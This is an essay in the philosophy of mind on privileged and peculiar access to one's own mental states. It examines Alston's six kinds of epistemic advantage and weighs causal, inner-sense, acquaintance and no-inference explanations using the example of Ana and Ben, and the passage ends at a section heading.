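# Privileged self-knowledge: causal and inferential accounts

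## What it means to know your own mind better than others do

In philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own present mental states, such as beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. It does not include knowledge of one's own height. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have believed that self-knowledge differs markedly from knowledge of everything else, including other people's minds. They agree far less about how it differs. Some philosophers have held that people cannot be wrong about their own minds, many more that people are usually right, and a few that there is nothing special to explain.

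Suppose Ana believes that the shop is closed today, and her friend Ben wants to know what she believes. He can look for evidence in her behavior, such as whether she leaves her shopping bag on its hook and plans supper out of tins, or he can ask her and take her word for it. Ana can answer without checking her own behavior, and she would be more confident in her answer than Ben would be in his.

Ana's advantage over Ben seems to be in knowing that she *believes* the shop is closed. The shop may in fact be open, and Ben may know its opening hours better than she does. Philosophers use the term "self-ascription" for a judgement or statement that one is oneself in a certain mental state. "I believe the shop is closed" is a self-ascription, but "the shop is closed" is not.

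### Privileged and peculiar access

Ana seems better placed than Ben to know her own mind, and she seems to use a method that he cannot use. Alex Byrne distinguishes these two advantages in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). People have *privileged access* to their mental states if their beliefs about those states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their corresponding beliefs about other people's states. They have *peculiar access* if they can know their own states in a way that they cannot know anyone else's. Byrne's definition of privileged access compares Ana's beliefs about her own mind with her beliefs about Ben's. Comparing Ana's and Ben's beliefs about Ana's mind gives much the same result, as long as people are about equally good at reading one another.

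Privileged access is only comparative, so Ana could have it while being rather bad at knowing her own mind. In *Introspection and Evidence*, Byrne imagines a novice astronomer who mistakes the pole star for Venus and so is often wrong about whether he sees a planet. He will be wrong even more often about whether a colleague sees one, since her eyes may be shut or her telescope may point somewhere he doesn't expect. Winokur (2022) describes the advantage as systematic though not universal, so Ana can still have it if Ben knows better on a single occasion.

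Byrne holds that neither privileged access nor peculiar access entails the other. Suppose Ana had no private method and worked out her beliefs as Ben does, from what she says and does. She would still know them better than he does, because she is present all day and Ben sees her for an hour. She would then have privileged access without peculiar access. Gilbert Ryle suspected that people's knowledge of themselves differs from their knowledge of others at most in degree, in roughly this way.

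*The Value of Privileged Access* mentions the reverse case, in which a thinker's private way of knowing her mind leaves her less secure than an outsider's method would. Suppose Ana has an inner signal that only she can feel, and it is right 80% of the time. Ben has kept notes on her habits for years and is right 95% of the time. Ana then has peculiar access to her mind but not privileged access, because Ben's method is more reliable. If 80% is too low for knowledge, the example works with any figure that is high enough, as long as Ben's is higher.

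*The Value of Privileged Access* uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean being in the strongest position of anyone to know something *because* one's method is private. The reason given is that a definition based on security alone would include too much. A man alone in his flat may be the only person who knows that a spider is crossing his wall, but nobody wants to call that privileged access. Byrne's definition already excludes this case, though, because it covers only mental states. It also leaves open whether peculiar access explains privileged access. Byrne thinks it presumably does, but that is a substantive hypothesis, which a theory ought to establish and a definition shouldn't settle in advance.

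Accounts also differ in what they compare self-knowledge with. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) compares beliefs about one's own mind with beliefs about everyday objects as well as beliefs about other minds. Claiming an advantage over both goes further than Byrne's claim. According to the Stanford entry, perhaps the most widely accepted view is that self-knowledge is more secure than other empirical knowledge, such as perception. Eric Schwitzgebel, whom the entry quotes, suspects that judgements about the world are more secure than judgements about one's own experience. Even if he is right, Ana may know what she believes better than Ben does, though not better than she knows that there is a cup in her hand.

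### Stronger and weaker claims

How much one can plausibly claim for Ana's self-knowledge depends on the kind of mental state, and the boldest claims have always looked more plausible for pains than for beliefs. A pain is a passing state, which philosophers call occurrent. So is a judgement, if that means the event of concluding something at a particular moment. A belief is a standing state. Ana still believes that the shop is closed while she is asleep, and her belief consists at least partly in dispositions, such as to stay at home when she wants bread and to be surprised if a neighbour comes back with some.

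The boldest of them is *infallibility*, the claim that it is impossible to believe that one is in a certain mental state without being in it. It is usually traced to Descartes, who thought a demon might deceive him about whether there is any light, but not about whether he seems to see light. Infallibility is plainly false as a claim about every belief people hold about themselves. The Stanford entry describes Kate, who believes her therapist, because she trusts him, when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate in fact trusts her mother, so she now has a false belief about her own attitude.

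Defenders can reply that Kate took somebody's word for it, and can restrict the claim to beliefs that come from introspection, meaning whatever unaided first-person method people ordinarily use. An example from Paul Churchland, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, is meant to challenge this restricted claim. Interrogators briefly press a hot iron against a captured spy's back nineteen times, then use an ice cube the twentieth time. The spy, expecting the iron, thinks for a moment that he is in pain. The example is good but not conclusive, because a defender can say that the spy was right, since the expectation produced a moment of real pain.

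*Varieties of Privileged Access* (Alston 1971) contains a more general argument: to know a particular fact, a person has to bring it under a general concept, and they can always pick the wrong one. Ana, for example, has to class her state as a belief rather than a guess or a hope. Followers of Wittgenstein go further and say that where a person cannot be wrong, it means nothing to say that they are right. But "I exist" seems to be a counterexample, since nobody can think it falsely and yet it is true when Ana thinks it.

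Conversely, a state is *self-intimating* if being in it suffices for knowing that one is in it. Alston calls this "omniscience". Someone could be infallible without having self-intimating states if all her beliefs about her mind were true but she had no beliefs about large parts of it. Someone whose states were all self-intimating might still sometimes ascribe to herself a state she wasn't in. Kate is a counterexample to both infallibility and self-intimation, since she wrongly believes that she distrusts her mother and doesn't know that she trusts her.

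David Armstrong challenged self-intimation for passing states with the example of a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" after miles of competent driving and realises that he has had no awareness of what he was doing, though he must have seen the road. One could reply that he was aware of seeing it and forgot at once, which is hard to rule out. Self-intimation faces a worse problem with standing beliefs, and this one follows from its definition. Knowing something involves believing it, so if Ana's belief about the shop suffices for her knowing that she has it, she also believes that she has it. She must then know that she has this second belief, which requires a third, and so on without end.

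More recent defenders have therefore added conditions. Roderick Chisholm limited the claim to conscious states that the person reflects on. Sydney Shoemaker defended a version for the beliefs and desires of a thinker who has the necessary concepts and, perhaps, considers the matter.

*First-person authority* is a different kind of claim, about conversation. Listeners presume that what people say about their own minds is true. When Ana says "the shop is closed", Ben may answer "no, it isn't". But if she says "I believe the shop is closed", it would ordinarily be bizarre for him to answer "no, you don't". The Stanford entry reports a view, sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, that this presumption comes from social and linguistic norms and not from any superior knowledge. Whether or not that view is right, a person can have authority without knowledge, or the reverse. People might defer to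 Ana about her beliefs out of courtesy, or might ignore her even though she was nearly always right. Ben's deference is therefore weak evidence that Ana knows what she believes.

### Alston's survey

Philosophers have used the phrase "privileged access" for most of these claims and many others. To list them, Alston began with a standard analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. He then asked which of these conditions might guarantee the others when the topic is one's own current mental state, and arrived at six kinds of advantage.

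| Alston's term | The guarantee | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Infallibility | If Ana believes she is in the state, she knows it | States she is unaware of |
| Omniscience (self-intimation) | If Ana is in the state, she knows it | False beliefs about states she is not in |
| Indubitability | If Ana believes it, nobody can have grounds for doubting that she knows it | Mistakes that nobody could have grounds to suspect |
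| Incorrigibility | If Ana believes it, nobody else can show that she is wrong | Mistakes that others have some reason to suspect |
| Truth-sufficiency | If it is true, Ana would be justified in believing it | Unawareness, and unjustified false beliefs |
| Self-warrant | If Ana believes it, she is justified | Unawareness, and mistakes that others can prove |

Alston uses "indubitability" to mean that there could be no *grounds* for doubt. He points out that being unable to doubt something is no advantage, since small children often cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken. He takes the notion of incorrigibility from A. J. Ayer, who held that a person's word about his present thoughts and feelings is "sovereign" even though he may be wrong.

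Each of the six has several versions, some with a guarantee and some without. The guarantee can come from logic, from the norms that govern justified belief, or from psychological laws combined with such norms. Four of the six can have a guarantee from any of these sources. Infallibility and omniscience can have only the first and third kinds, because no norm can make a belief true. (Alston compares this to a city council, which can't rid its public housing of rats by passing an ordinance that says it has none.) That makes sixteen versions with a guarantee. Each of the six also has three versions without one, in which the advantage in fact always holds, usually holds, or holds in normal conditions. These eighteen bring the total to 34.

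Distinguishing these versions reveals a gap in an argument by Bruce Aune that Alston discusses. Aune argued that people can be mistaken about their own experience and concluded that only empirical evidence of reliability could now support their reports. But showing that Ana can be wrong does not refute self-warrant, the version Alston finds most defensible.

However, justified beliefs can be false, so Ana might have self-warrant about every one of her states and still be right less often than Ben. André Gallois also objects, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that self-warrant explains nothing. He thinks it amounts to justification without evidence, which is where an explanation would have to begin.

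### Direct knowledge, inference and evidence

People often say that Ana knows her own mind "directly". Alston separates two things this might mean. He calls the first *causal immediacy*. Ana's belief about the shop affects her behaviour, Ben perceives the behaviour, and his perception produces his belief about her. On this view, no such intermediaries stand between Ana's mental state and her own knowledge of it, so less can go wrong. Alston found the idea intelligible but useless as a test, because nobody in 1971 knew what causal processes lead from a mental state to a belief about it, so nobody could rule out intermediaries.

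In Alston's other sense, *epistemic immediacy*, knowledge is direct if it is justified by something other than further knowledge. Alston knows of a fire at the corner of Huron and 5th because he read about it in the *Ann Arbor News*. His justification is his knowledge that the paper reported the fire and is reliable, so he knows of the fire indirectly. But when he believes that he feels disturbed, he can find no other knowledge that his justification depends on.

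A belief can be direct in one sense but not the other. Light, eye and brain all intervene between a fire in the grate and the belief that it is burning, yet many philosophers hold that seeing the fire justifies the belief without help from any other knowledge. Conversely, a single quick step of reasoning could involve only a short causal chain, but the conclusion would still depend on a premise.

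Such a step is an inference, in which one forms a belief on the basis of one or more others, the premises. Ben infers consciously if he thinks "her bag is on the hook, so she isn't going out, so she must believe that the shop is closed", but often he won't. Alston says he can see that a companion is dejected without being aware of any reasoning from the companion's face and voice. If only conscious inference counts, Ben sometimes knows another mind without inference, just as Ana knows her own. If unconscious inference counts too, Ana's quick and effortless answer does not show that she made none. *The Value of Privileged Access* adds that inference and privacy are independent, since there could be a kind of inference that works only for oneself, and vision, which anybody can use, involves no inference on some views.

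Evidence is harder to define. Byrne lists philosophers who take a person's evidence to be what she is thinking of at the time, what she knows, what she is certain of, or her experience. If evidence is experience, Ana's headache is itself evidence that she has a headache. But if evidence is knowledge, the headache gives her no evidence until she knows about it, and by then we already need to explain how she knows.

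Another dispute, over what makes a true belief knowledge, affects almost everything philosophers say about "security". According to *reliabilism*, an externalist view, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Suppose some mechanism in Ana's brain takes in her beliefs and reliably produces beliefs about them. For a reliabilist, Ana thereby knows what she believes, even if she has never heard of the mechanism and cannot say how she can tell. Internalists instead require that the thinker have reasons available to her that make the belief sensible from her own standpoint.

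*The Value of Privileged Access* takes high security to mean near-perfect reliability on externalist views and something close to certainty on internalist ones. The ranking of Ana and Ben might therefore depend on which measure is used. Ana is more secure by the reliabilist measure because her mechanism is flawless, even though she can give no reasons for her beliefs. Ben, who has pages of notes but a somewhat worse record, may be more secure by the internalist measure.

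### What needs explaining

Hardly anyone now defends infallibility or self-intimation for every mental state, so the debate is mainly about the comparative claim that people know their own minds better than others do. This may be true of headaches but not of motives. Whether it is true is at least partly an empirical question, and some psychology experiments have given reason to doubt it.

Possible explanations for the advantage, if it exists, include a short causal route from the state to the belief about it, the absence of inference, and inference from something that only Ana has. Some philosophers think that no route of any kind explains it. A good answer would explain both why only Ana can use her method and why it is better than Ben's, and an account might easily do one without the other.

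It is also unclear whether people could have lacked this advantage. Alston describes a world in which people's reports of their feelings and thoughts are no better a guide to what happens next than their reports of their surroundings, and he presents it as an objection that a defender of self-warrant must meet. Armstrong thought that even the privacy of the method was accidental, since the mechanism that monitors one person's states could in principle be connected to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions similar thought experiments about telepathy and about two people whose brains are wired together. If Ben were wired to Ana in this way, she would lose her peculiar access, and perhaps her privileged access too. Shoemaker, by contrast, argued that a rational thinker who has the concept of belief could not lack the capacity to know her own beliefs in the first-person way.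 If he was right, a mechanism that Ana might have been born without cannot fully explain her advantage.

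## Explanations that appeal to a short causal route

On Alston's idea of causal immediacy, less can go wrong on the way from Ana's belief to her own knowledge of it than on the way to Ben, much as a message usually survives better when it passes through fewer people. The *causal-shortness account* turns this thought into an explanation. People know their own minds better than others do because fewer causal steps lead from a mental state to the person's own belief about it than to anyone else's. Applied to Ana and Ben, the argument is:

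1. Ana's belief that the shop is closed causes her to believe that she has it. It also causes Ben, by way of what she does, to believe that she has it.
2. The causal chain that ends in Ana's belief about herself has fewer links than the chain that ends in Ben's belief about her.
3. Every link is an opportunity for error, so a belief at the end of a shorter chain is more likely to be true.
4. Therefore Ana's belief about what she believes is more likely to be true than Ben's.

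This argument is a reconstruction, and no philosopher seems to have defended it in print in this bare form, though there are related views. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe, without endorsing, an orthodox view on which other people can discern someone's mental states only by way of the external world, which makes room for error. That view contrasts a route through the world with no intermediary at all, not a long route with a short one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Bertrand Russell, David Chalmers and Brie Gertler, among others, the similar thought that a causal gap separates a perception from its object and allows errors that cannot arise when one directly apprehends a sensation. Here too, the advantage comes from having no gap. Philosophers who think that a causal chain produces self-knowledge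 usually appeal to the chain's reliability and say little about its length.

### Scanners and monitors

John Locke thought that people have a faculty for perceiving the operations of their own minds, and that it can properly be called "internal Sense" even though it has nothing to do with external objects. Modern theories of inner sense keep the idea that something in the mind detects mental states and produces beliefs about them.

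David Armstrong holds that mental states are brain states and that introspection is the brain scanning itself. If Ana believes that the shop is closed, scanning can take that belief as input and produce a second state, her awareness that she believes it. The two states are as distinct as a cup and a belief about the cup, so either can exist without the other. The scanner may miss a belief that Ana has, or indicate one that she doesn't have. A further scan could make her aware of her awareness, but a finite brain can't add scans without end, so she is always in some state that she is unaware of. Armstrong's theory therefore avoids the endless series of beliefs that threatens self-intimation.

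According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection, Armstrong appears to have thought of scanning as quick, simple and more or less continuous, with little interference from the rest of the mind. If the scanner is reliable, its output counts as knowledge by reliabilist standards. The comparison with perception is loose, as Shoemaker pointed out and defenders of inner sense admit, because introspection has no organ and people don't become aware of their beliefs by having sensations of them.

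Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2003) describe the mechanism in more detail. They picture the mind as having a "belief box" and a "desire box". The boxes are metaphors for functional roles. The representation *the shop is closed* is in Ana's belief box if it does what beliefs do, such as stopping her from setting out for bread. Their Monitoring Mechanism copies this representation, embeds the copy in the frame *I believe that ___*, and puts the result in the belief box. Ana now believes that she believes that the shop is closed. If she wants the shop to be open, the mechanism copies *the shop is open* from the desire box, embeds it in *I desire that ___*, and puts that in the belief box too.

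The copying would explain why Ana rarely mistakes what her belief is about. Her belief about herself reuses the original representation, so the two have the same content, even if that content depends partly on her surroundings, as content externalists hold.

Nichols and Stich add that such a mechanism would be "trivial to implement". In *The peculiarity and contingency of the introspection of belief*, De Brasi (2015) defends their kind of theory but doubts that copying beliefs would be so easy. A belief has complex properties that give it its content and role, and nobody yet knows how hard these are to copy. Copying itself is common in organisms, since cells copy their DNA whenever they divide.

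Something also has to deliver the right belief to the mechanism. Ana has countless beliefs, and when Ben asks about the shop, the mechanism has to receive the one about the shop. De Brasi has no theory of this step, though he suggests that it may be the same process that supplies beliefs to speech when someone says the first thing that comes to mind. Christopher Hill thinks that judgements about standing beliefs require complicated searches of long-term memory. If he is right, copying, embedding and storing are only the last steps in a much longer route.

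Alvin Goldman (2006) objects that Nichols and Stich never explain how the mechanism distinguishes beliefs from desires. A state is a belief because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause, and a simple copying device cannot detect these tendencies. Nichols and Stich might answer that the device doesn't need to detect them, because one part is connected only to the belief box and another only to the desire box. But the boxes are metaphors for causal roles, so we would still need to know how one part comes to be connected to all and only the states with the role of belief. Goldman also asks how the mechanism registers the strength of a state. Ana may be nearly certain or only fairly confident that the shop is closed, and the frame *I believe that ___* omits this difference.

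In Goldman's own theory, Ana attends to her state and classifies it as a belief held with a certain degree of confidence, much as vision sorts objects into broad kinds. She can't identify the content by classifying it, because there are far too many possible contents for her to have a category for each. Instead she *redeploys* the content, using it again in her belief about the state, as in Nichols and Stich's copying. Goldman thinks that a visual experience has a different format from belief, so the mind has to translate it before forming a belief with that content. His route has more steps than Nichols and Stich's, but that doesn't obviously make it worse, because the classifying step is meant to prevent mistakes about what kind of state Ana is in.

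Neither Goldman nor Nichols and Stich think people always know themselves in this way. People sometimes confabulate, sincerely reporting attitudes or reasons they didn't have. Inner sense theorists attribute these reports to another method, in which people interpret themselves as they would interpret somebody else.

Nichols and Stich cite autism and schizophrenia as evidence that reasoning about minds and reporting one's own mental states depend on separate capacities. They argue that autistic people do badly on tests of reasoning about minds but describe their own mental states in autobiographies, whereas people with schizophrenia reason well about minds but have trouble reporting their own thoughts or recognising their own actions. De Brasi, who supports their view, calls this evidence compatible with two mechanisms but inconclusive.

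Peter Carruthers raises a different objection in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011). Anyone who posits two methods needs a principled account of when people use each, and he thinks nobody has produced one that fits all the data. This matters for Ana because, if she sometimes interprets herself without noticing, she may be using Ben's method when she seems to be using her own.

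### Length and reliability

None of these theories depends on the monitoring route being short, though a shorter route could be more reliable. If each link in a chain works with probability *r*, links fail independently, and any failure spoils the result, then a chain of *n* links works with probability *r*ⁿ.

Suppose Ana's chain has two links, one that copies and embeds her belief and one that stores the result, while Ben's has six. Ana's belief that the shop is closed leads her to decide against going out, so she leaves her bag on its hook. The bag reflects light into Ben's eyes, which gives him a visual experience. The experience leads him to judge that the bag is on the hook, and from this he concludes that Ana believes the shop is closed.

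The length of a causal chain matters only because it affects the reliability of the whole chain. If every link works 98% of the time, Ana, with two links, is right 96% of the time (0.98²) and Ben, with six, is right 89% of the time (0.98⁶), as the causal-shortness account predicts. But if Ana's links each work only 90% of the time, she is right 81% of the time (0.90²), which is less often than Ben, whose links still work 98% of the time.

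Real links are also unlikely to be equally reliable. Suppose that Ben's first five links each work 99.9% of the time, but the last, from the bag to Ana's belief, works only 70% of the time because she may have stayed in for some other reason. Ben is then right 69.7% of the time. Removing four of the five good links would raise this to only 69.9%. He is often wrong because the bag is poor evidence of what Ana believes, and a shorter causal route to the bag would hardly help.

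The assumptions behind the calculation can also fail. If tiredness makes both of Ana's links fail on the same occasions, two links that are each 0.90 reliable make a route that is 0.90 reliable, not 0.81. A failure also doesn't have to spoil the result. Ben may misread the bag and then correct himself when he notices the tins on the counter. Steps that check for mistakes make a route both longer and more reliable.

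Length matters when one route contains the other. If Ben asks Ana what she believes and takes her word for it, his route includes all of hers, plus her speaking and his hearing and believing her. If a failure at any step makes the result wrong, he cannot be right more often than she is. The causal-shortness account therefore explains why hearsay about Ana's mind is no more reliable than its source. But Ben can also watch her, and then his route need not include her belief about herself. Even when he asks, he may be able to correct for her habits, such as a tendency to say she is sure when she is only guessing.

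Shorter chains are more reliable if their links are alike, so a defender could limit the claim to cases where other things are equal. But Ana's links are processes in her brain, while Ben's include a bag, a beam of light and a guess. An explanation of her advantage therefore has to include why her links are good ones, which Nichols and Stich try to show with copying. Whether they are good is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from one kind of state to another. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, argues that introspection has no privilege over methods that study the mind from outside, and that these methods can prevail when the two conflict.

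### Counting the links

It is also hard to say how many links a chain has. Nichols and Stich's copying is one link if we describe the mind's functional parts, but many if we describe the neurons involved. The same is true of Ben's seeing the bag. Dividing the links more finely doesn't change how reliable the whole chain is. A link that works 98% of the time is equivalent to two links that each work about 99% of the time, since 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.98. We can therefore describe Ana's chain as having as many links as we like without making her any less secure.

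Routes can also be compared by time, distance or computation. Time and distance have no fixed relation to error. For example, a letter takes longer than a rumour but is usually more accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a definition for AI systems, from Song and colleagues, that compares a system's own process with outside processes that use the same amount of computation or less.

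A more promising idea is to ask whether the route leaves the head, rather than how many steps it has, as in the orthodox view that Comșa and Shanahan describe. Bad light, misleading appearances and deliberate deception can interfere with Ben's route but not with Ana's. This difference is real, but it concerns where the route runs, not how long it is. A route that stays inside the head can also be unreliable, since people often misremember telephone numbers.

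### Short routes that yield no knowledge

Philosophers generally agree that people cannot introspect the early stages of vision or the detection of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. If Ben is a vision scientist, he knows more about Ana's early visual processing than she does, even though it happens in her brain. A defender of the causal-shortness account can reply that the account only compares routes that end in a belief, and that no inner route leads from early vision to a belief about early vision. That reply is fair, but it requires a further explanation of why some mental states have such a route and others don't, which shortness cannot provide.

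A short causal route may also produce a true belief that isn't knowledge. Suppose that a brain injury makes Ana form the belief *I believe that the shop is closed* whenever she has any belief about whether the shop is open. Today she does believe that the shop is closed, so her belief about herself is true, and a single causal link produced it. But she would have formed the same belief about herself if she had thought that the shop was open, so she doesn't know what she believes.

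In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler imagines that an evil genius is controlling her thoughts and makes her judge that an evil genius is controlling her thoughts. This control both causes the judgement and makes it true, yet she doesn't know that it is true.

Causal theorists have a good reply to both cases. They never claimed that a causal link was enough, because the link also has to be reliable. Ana's injured brain produces the same answer whatever she believes about the shop, and the evil genius could presumably have made Gertler judge anything he liked. This reply defends inner sense theories by appealing to reliability, so it doesn't support the claim that Ana knows *because* her route is short.

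It won't satisfy internalists either, since the scanner still gives Ana no reasons. Christopher Peacocke calls theories of this kind "no-reasons" accounts. De Brasi accepts that the relation between the belief and the self-ascription is "brutely causal" and doesn't involve evidence. He thinks reliabilism goes naturally with such a theory.

### A wire from Ana's brain to Ben's

Suppose a surgeon connects Ana's belief box to a monitoring mechanism in Ben's brain. The mechanism copies *the shop is closed*, embeds the copy in the frame *Ana believes that ___*, and puts the result in Ben's belief box. William Lycan writes about this sort of "special rewiring". Ben's route to Ana's belief is now about as short as her own. If his mechanism is better than hers, he will know what she believes better than she does.

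Gertler thinks that cases like this reveal a fault in causal theories. In an earlier paper (2000), she argued that if a thought merely causes the thinker's awareness of it, the difference between knowing oneself and knowing others isn't principled. Her objection draws on what she calls the Cartesian intuition, that people have privileged access to their own minds in every possible world, including worlds with unusual surgery. She limits the intuition to passing states, so it could apply to Ana's headache but not to her standing belief about the shop.

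Armstrong accepted the consequence that worries Gertler and counted it in favour of inner sense. He thought telepathy was possible, understood it as direct, non-inferential awareness of another person's mental states, and held that a theory of introspection should leave room for it.

De Brasi agrees and doubts that most people share the Cartesian intuition. He mentions psychiatric patients who report that another person's thoughts come into their minds. One patient attributed the thoughts to "this chap, Chris". At most, these reports suggest that people can make sense of the idea of direct access to another mind, not that anyone has had it.

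A defender of the Cartesian intuition might answer that the wire would make Ana's belief Ben's too, so he would still be detecting only his own states. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on introspection notes that how to interpret such cases is open to dispute, but this answer looks weak for beliefs. Ben acquires a belief about Ana, not about the shop. He may still think the shop is open, set off to buy bread, and expect her to be surprised when he comes back with some. The answer is better for sensations. If the wire let Ben feel Ana's headache, it would be natural to say that he had a headache too.

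Armstrong's position seems reasonable if the task is to explain why people *in fact* know their own minds best. Suppose that only one tenant in a building has a window onto the courtyard. That explains why only she can see into it, even though the builder could have put in a second window. But the explanation is incomplete, because having the only window doesn't ensure a clear view. Similarly, the wiring of Ana's brain would explain her peculiar access, but only the quality of the mechanism could explain her privileged access. Shoemaker would reject even this explanation, because he denied that a rational thinker could be self-blind, or unable to know her own beliefs in the first-person way.

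### Acquaintance

If every causal link carries a risk, the safest route would have no links. In the calculation above, *r*⁰ is 1 whatever the value of *r*. Russell thought that people do have such awareness, which he called *acquaintance*. He defined it as being directly aware of something without inferring it or relying on any knowledge of truths. When Ana sees a table, light from the table reaches her eyes and causes an experience, so she can wonder whether something else caused the experience. When she pinches her arm and attends to the feeling, she cannot wonder in the same way whether the feeling is there, because nothing seems to stand between her and the feeling.

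Gertler defends a more cautious version. She claims that some introspective knowledge consists of judgements that meet three conditions:

1. A direct tie, and not merely a causal one, connects the judgement to its *truthmaker*, the thing that makes it true.
2. The judgement depends for its justification only on the thinker's conscious states at the time.
3. The judgement has stronger justification than any empirical judgement that fails to meet the first two conditions.

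According to Gertler, a judgement can be tied to a pain other than by cause and effect, because the pain can supply part of the judgement's content. David Papineau compares this to quotation. The thinker forms a thought like *the experience: ___*, and the experience itself fills the blank. Chalmers says a thinker can form what he calls a direct phenomenal concept, which is based wholly on her attention to a quality of her experience.

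Gertler uses an example to explain how attending to a feeling differs from perception. Someone at a party points at a man and says "that man drinking a martini". The man's presence causes the speaker's impression of him, which can be mistaken, since his glass may contain water. When someone attends to a pinch, however, the feeling is itself part of how things seem to her, not merely a cause of how they seem. If she then judges *this quality is present in me now*, the quality she refers to makes her judgement true.

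Such a judgement is also immune to certain doubts. If Ana learns that a mad scientist may be causing her visual experiences, she loses her justification for believing that there is a table in front of her, but she is still justified in believing that she has the pinching feeling even if she learns that he may be causing it.

Gertler's claim requires only that there are *some* judgements of this kind, and she accepts that they may be rare. She also accepts that people make mistakes about their experiences. In her example, which comes from Shoemaker and is like that of the spy and the ice cube, a blindfolded fraternity pledge expects a razor and cries out at the touch of an icicle. Some experiences are also too complex to judge. A person who sees a hen with 48 speckles may be unable to tell by introspection that her experience isn't of a hen with 47.

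Gertler's remedy is for the thinker to be extremely cautious, giving up every judgement that goes beyond the feel of the experience until only the feel determines what she judges. Gertler invites readers to try this while pinching themselves, and reports that she finds the resulting judgement nearly impossible to doubt. Her report is some evidence, but someone who suspects that introspection is unreliable is unlikely to accept an introspective report as proof.

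This theory would give Gertler the principled difference between oneself and others that she finds missing in causal theories. A wire could give Ben reliable information about Ana's pain, but her pain could not be part of his judgement, at least not unless he felt it too.

William James raised the main difficulty in 1884. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that self-knowledge requires a person to classify a mental state, for example as pain or as coldness, as well as to be in direct contact with it. The fraternity pledge was in direct contact with his sensation but misclassified it. If Ana has to classify her pain to know that she is in pain, as Alston also thought, the exponent in the calculation goes back from zero to one.

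One answer is that she can refer to the feeling as *this quality* without first deciding what kind of quality it is. But the judgement may then be empty. Wittgenstein imagined a man who claims to know how tall he is and tries to prove it by laying his hand on top of his head. "I am this tall" is true, but the man hasn't learned his height. Similarly, "I feel *this*" may be true of anyone who feels anything.

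Ernest Sosa thinks that a real grasp of a sensation consists partly in abilities, such as telling pinches from tickles on other occasions. Gertler can't accept this, because abilities are not conscious states and her second condition allows only conscious states to justify the judgement. She replies that people can recognise pinches because they have grasped what a pinch feels like, so the ability is a result of the grasp and not a part of it.

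Her reply is coherent, but she acknowledges that it leaves the grasp itself unanalysed, and she doesn't claim to have proved that *this quality* expresses anything substantial. Even if it does, a judgement that has an experience as one of its parts lasts only as long as the experience, as Chalmers concedes, and this limits its use in speech and in generalising. When Ana tells Ben "I have a headache", she uses an ordinary concept that also covers yesterday's headache and Ben's, and James's point applies again.

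The other answer is to deny that knowledge requires classification. Russell held that acquaintance is a kind of knowledge, of things rather than truths, that involves no concepts or beliefs. Philosophers neglected this view for most of a century, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a recent revival and cites work by Duncan from 2026 among its defences. On this view, Ana knows her pain by being acquainted with it, without classifying it and so without any risk of misclassifying it.

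This answers James's objection directly, but it makes acquaintance less useful for explaining privileged access, which is an advantage in *beliefs*. Ana's acquaintance with her pain can't be true or false, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is more likely to be right than Ben's belief that she is in pain. Ana has to form a belief about her pain before the two can be compared, and she needs a concept of the pain to do that.

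Acquaintance also does not easily explain how Ana knows that she believes the shop is closed. It is most plausible for states that feel a certain way, and De Brasi maintains that beliefs have no feel. David Pitt argues that conscious thoughts do have a feel, and that people are acquainted with it. If Pitt is right, Ana may be acquainted with the thought *the shop is closed* as it passes through her mind. But the same words might occur to her because she is imagining the sign on the door or remembering last Sunday. To know that she has the belief, she would have to get from the passing thought to the standing belief, either by some causal mechanism or by inference.

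## Explanations that appeal to the absence of inference

If Ben asks Ana how she knows that she thinks the shop is closed, the question will probably puzzle her, because she doesn't seem to have worked it out from anything. Ben has to reason from what she says and does. The *no-inference account* uses this contrast to explain her advantage:

1. Ana knows what she believes without inferring it.
2. Ben can know what she believes only by inferring it.
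3. Knowledge that doesn't rest on inference is more secure than knowledge that does.
4. Therefore Ana knows what she believes more securely than Ben does.

Steps 1 and 2 are traditional. *The Epistemological Problem of Other Minds and the Knowledge Asymmetry* describes how they lead to the old problem of other minds: if I know my own mind in a way that I can't know anyone else's, how do I know anyone else's?

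Step 3 treats this difference as an advantage, which needs separate support. In *Self-knowledge: the Reality of Privileged Access*, Crispin Wright points out that "immediacy", by which he means at least the absence of inference, implies only that people know their own minds *differently*, not that they know them better.

The obvious support for step 3 is that an inference can go wrong in two ways. Ben may be wrong about the bag, or right about the bag but wrong about what it shows. Ana can't make either mistake if she makes no inference, but she might make others.

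### Is uninferred knowledge more secure?

Suppose Ben has a baseless hunch that Ana thinks the shop is closed. He made no mistake in reasoning, because he didn't reason at all, but he still doesn't know what she believes. Step 3 is about knowledge, and a lucky guess isn't knowledge, so the example doesn't strictly refute it. But then something besides the absence of inference has to make Ana's belief about what she thinks knowledge, and the same thing may also make that belief secure.

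Ordinary perception is a better test, since it does give people knowledge and, on many views, involves no inference. But it isn't always more accurate than reasoning. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, and a person can correct that impression by reasoning from what she knows about light and water.

Inference can also combine evidence. Suppose Ben has three independent signs of what Ana believes, each correct 80% of the time, and he goes with the majority. He will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If Ana's immediate impressions of her own beliefs were right only 85% of the time, she would be less reliable than Ben.

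Ana could also have an advantage even if she inferred everything, provided Ben lacked access to some of her premises. Byrne, for example, thinks Ana infers "I believe that the shop is closed" from "the shop is closed", an inference that would be unreliable if she used it to work out what anybody else believes. If a theory like this is true, privileged access doesn't require the absence of inference.

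### Can Ben see what Ana feels?

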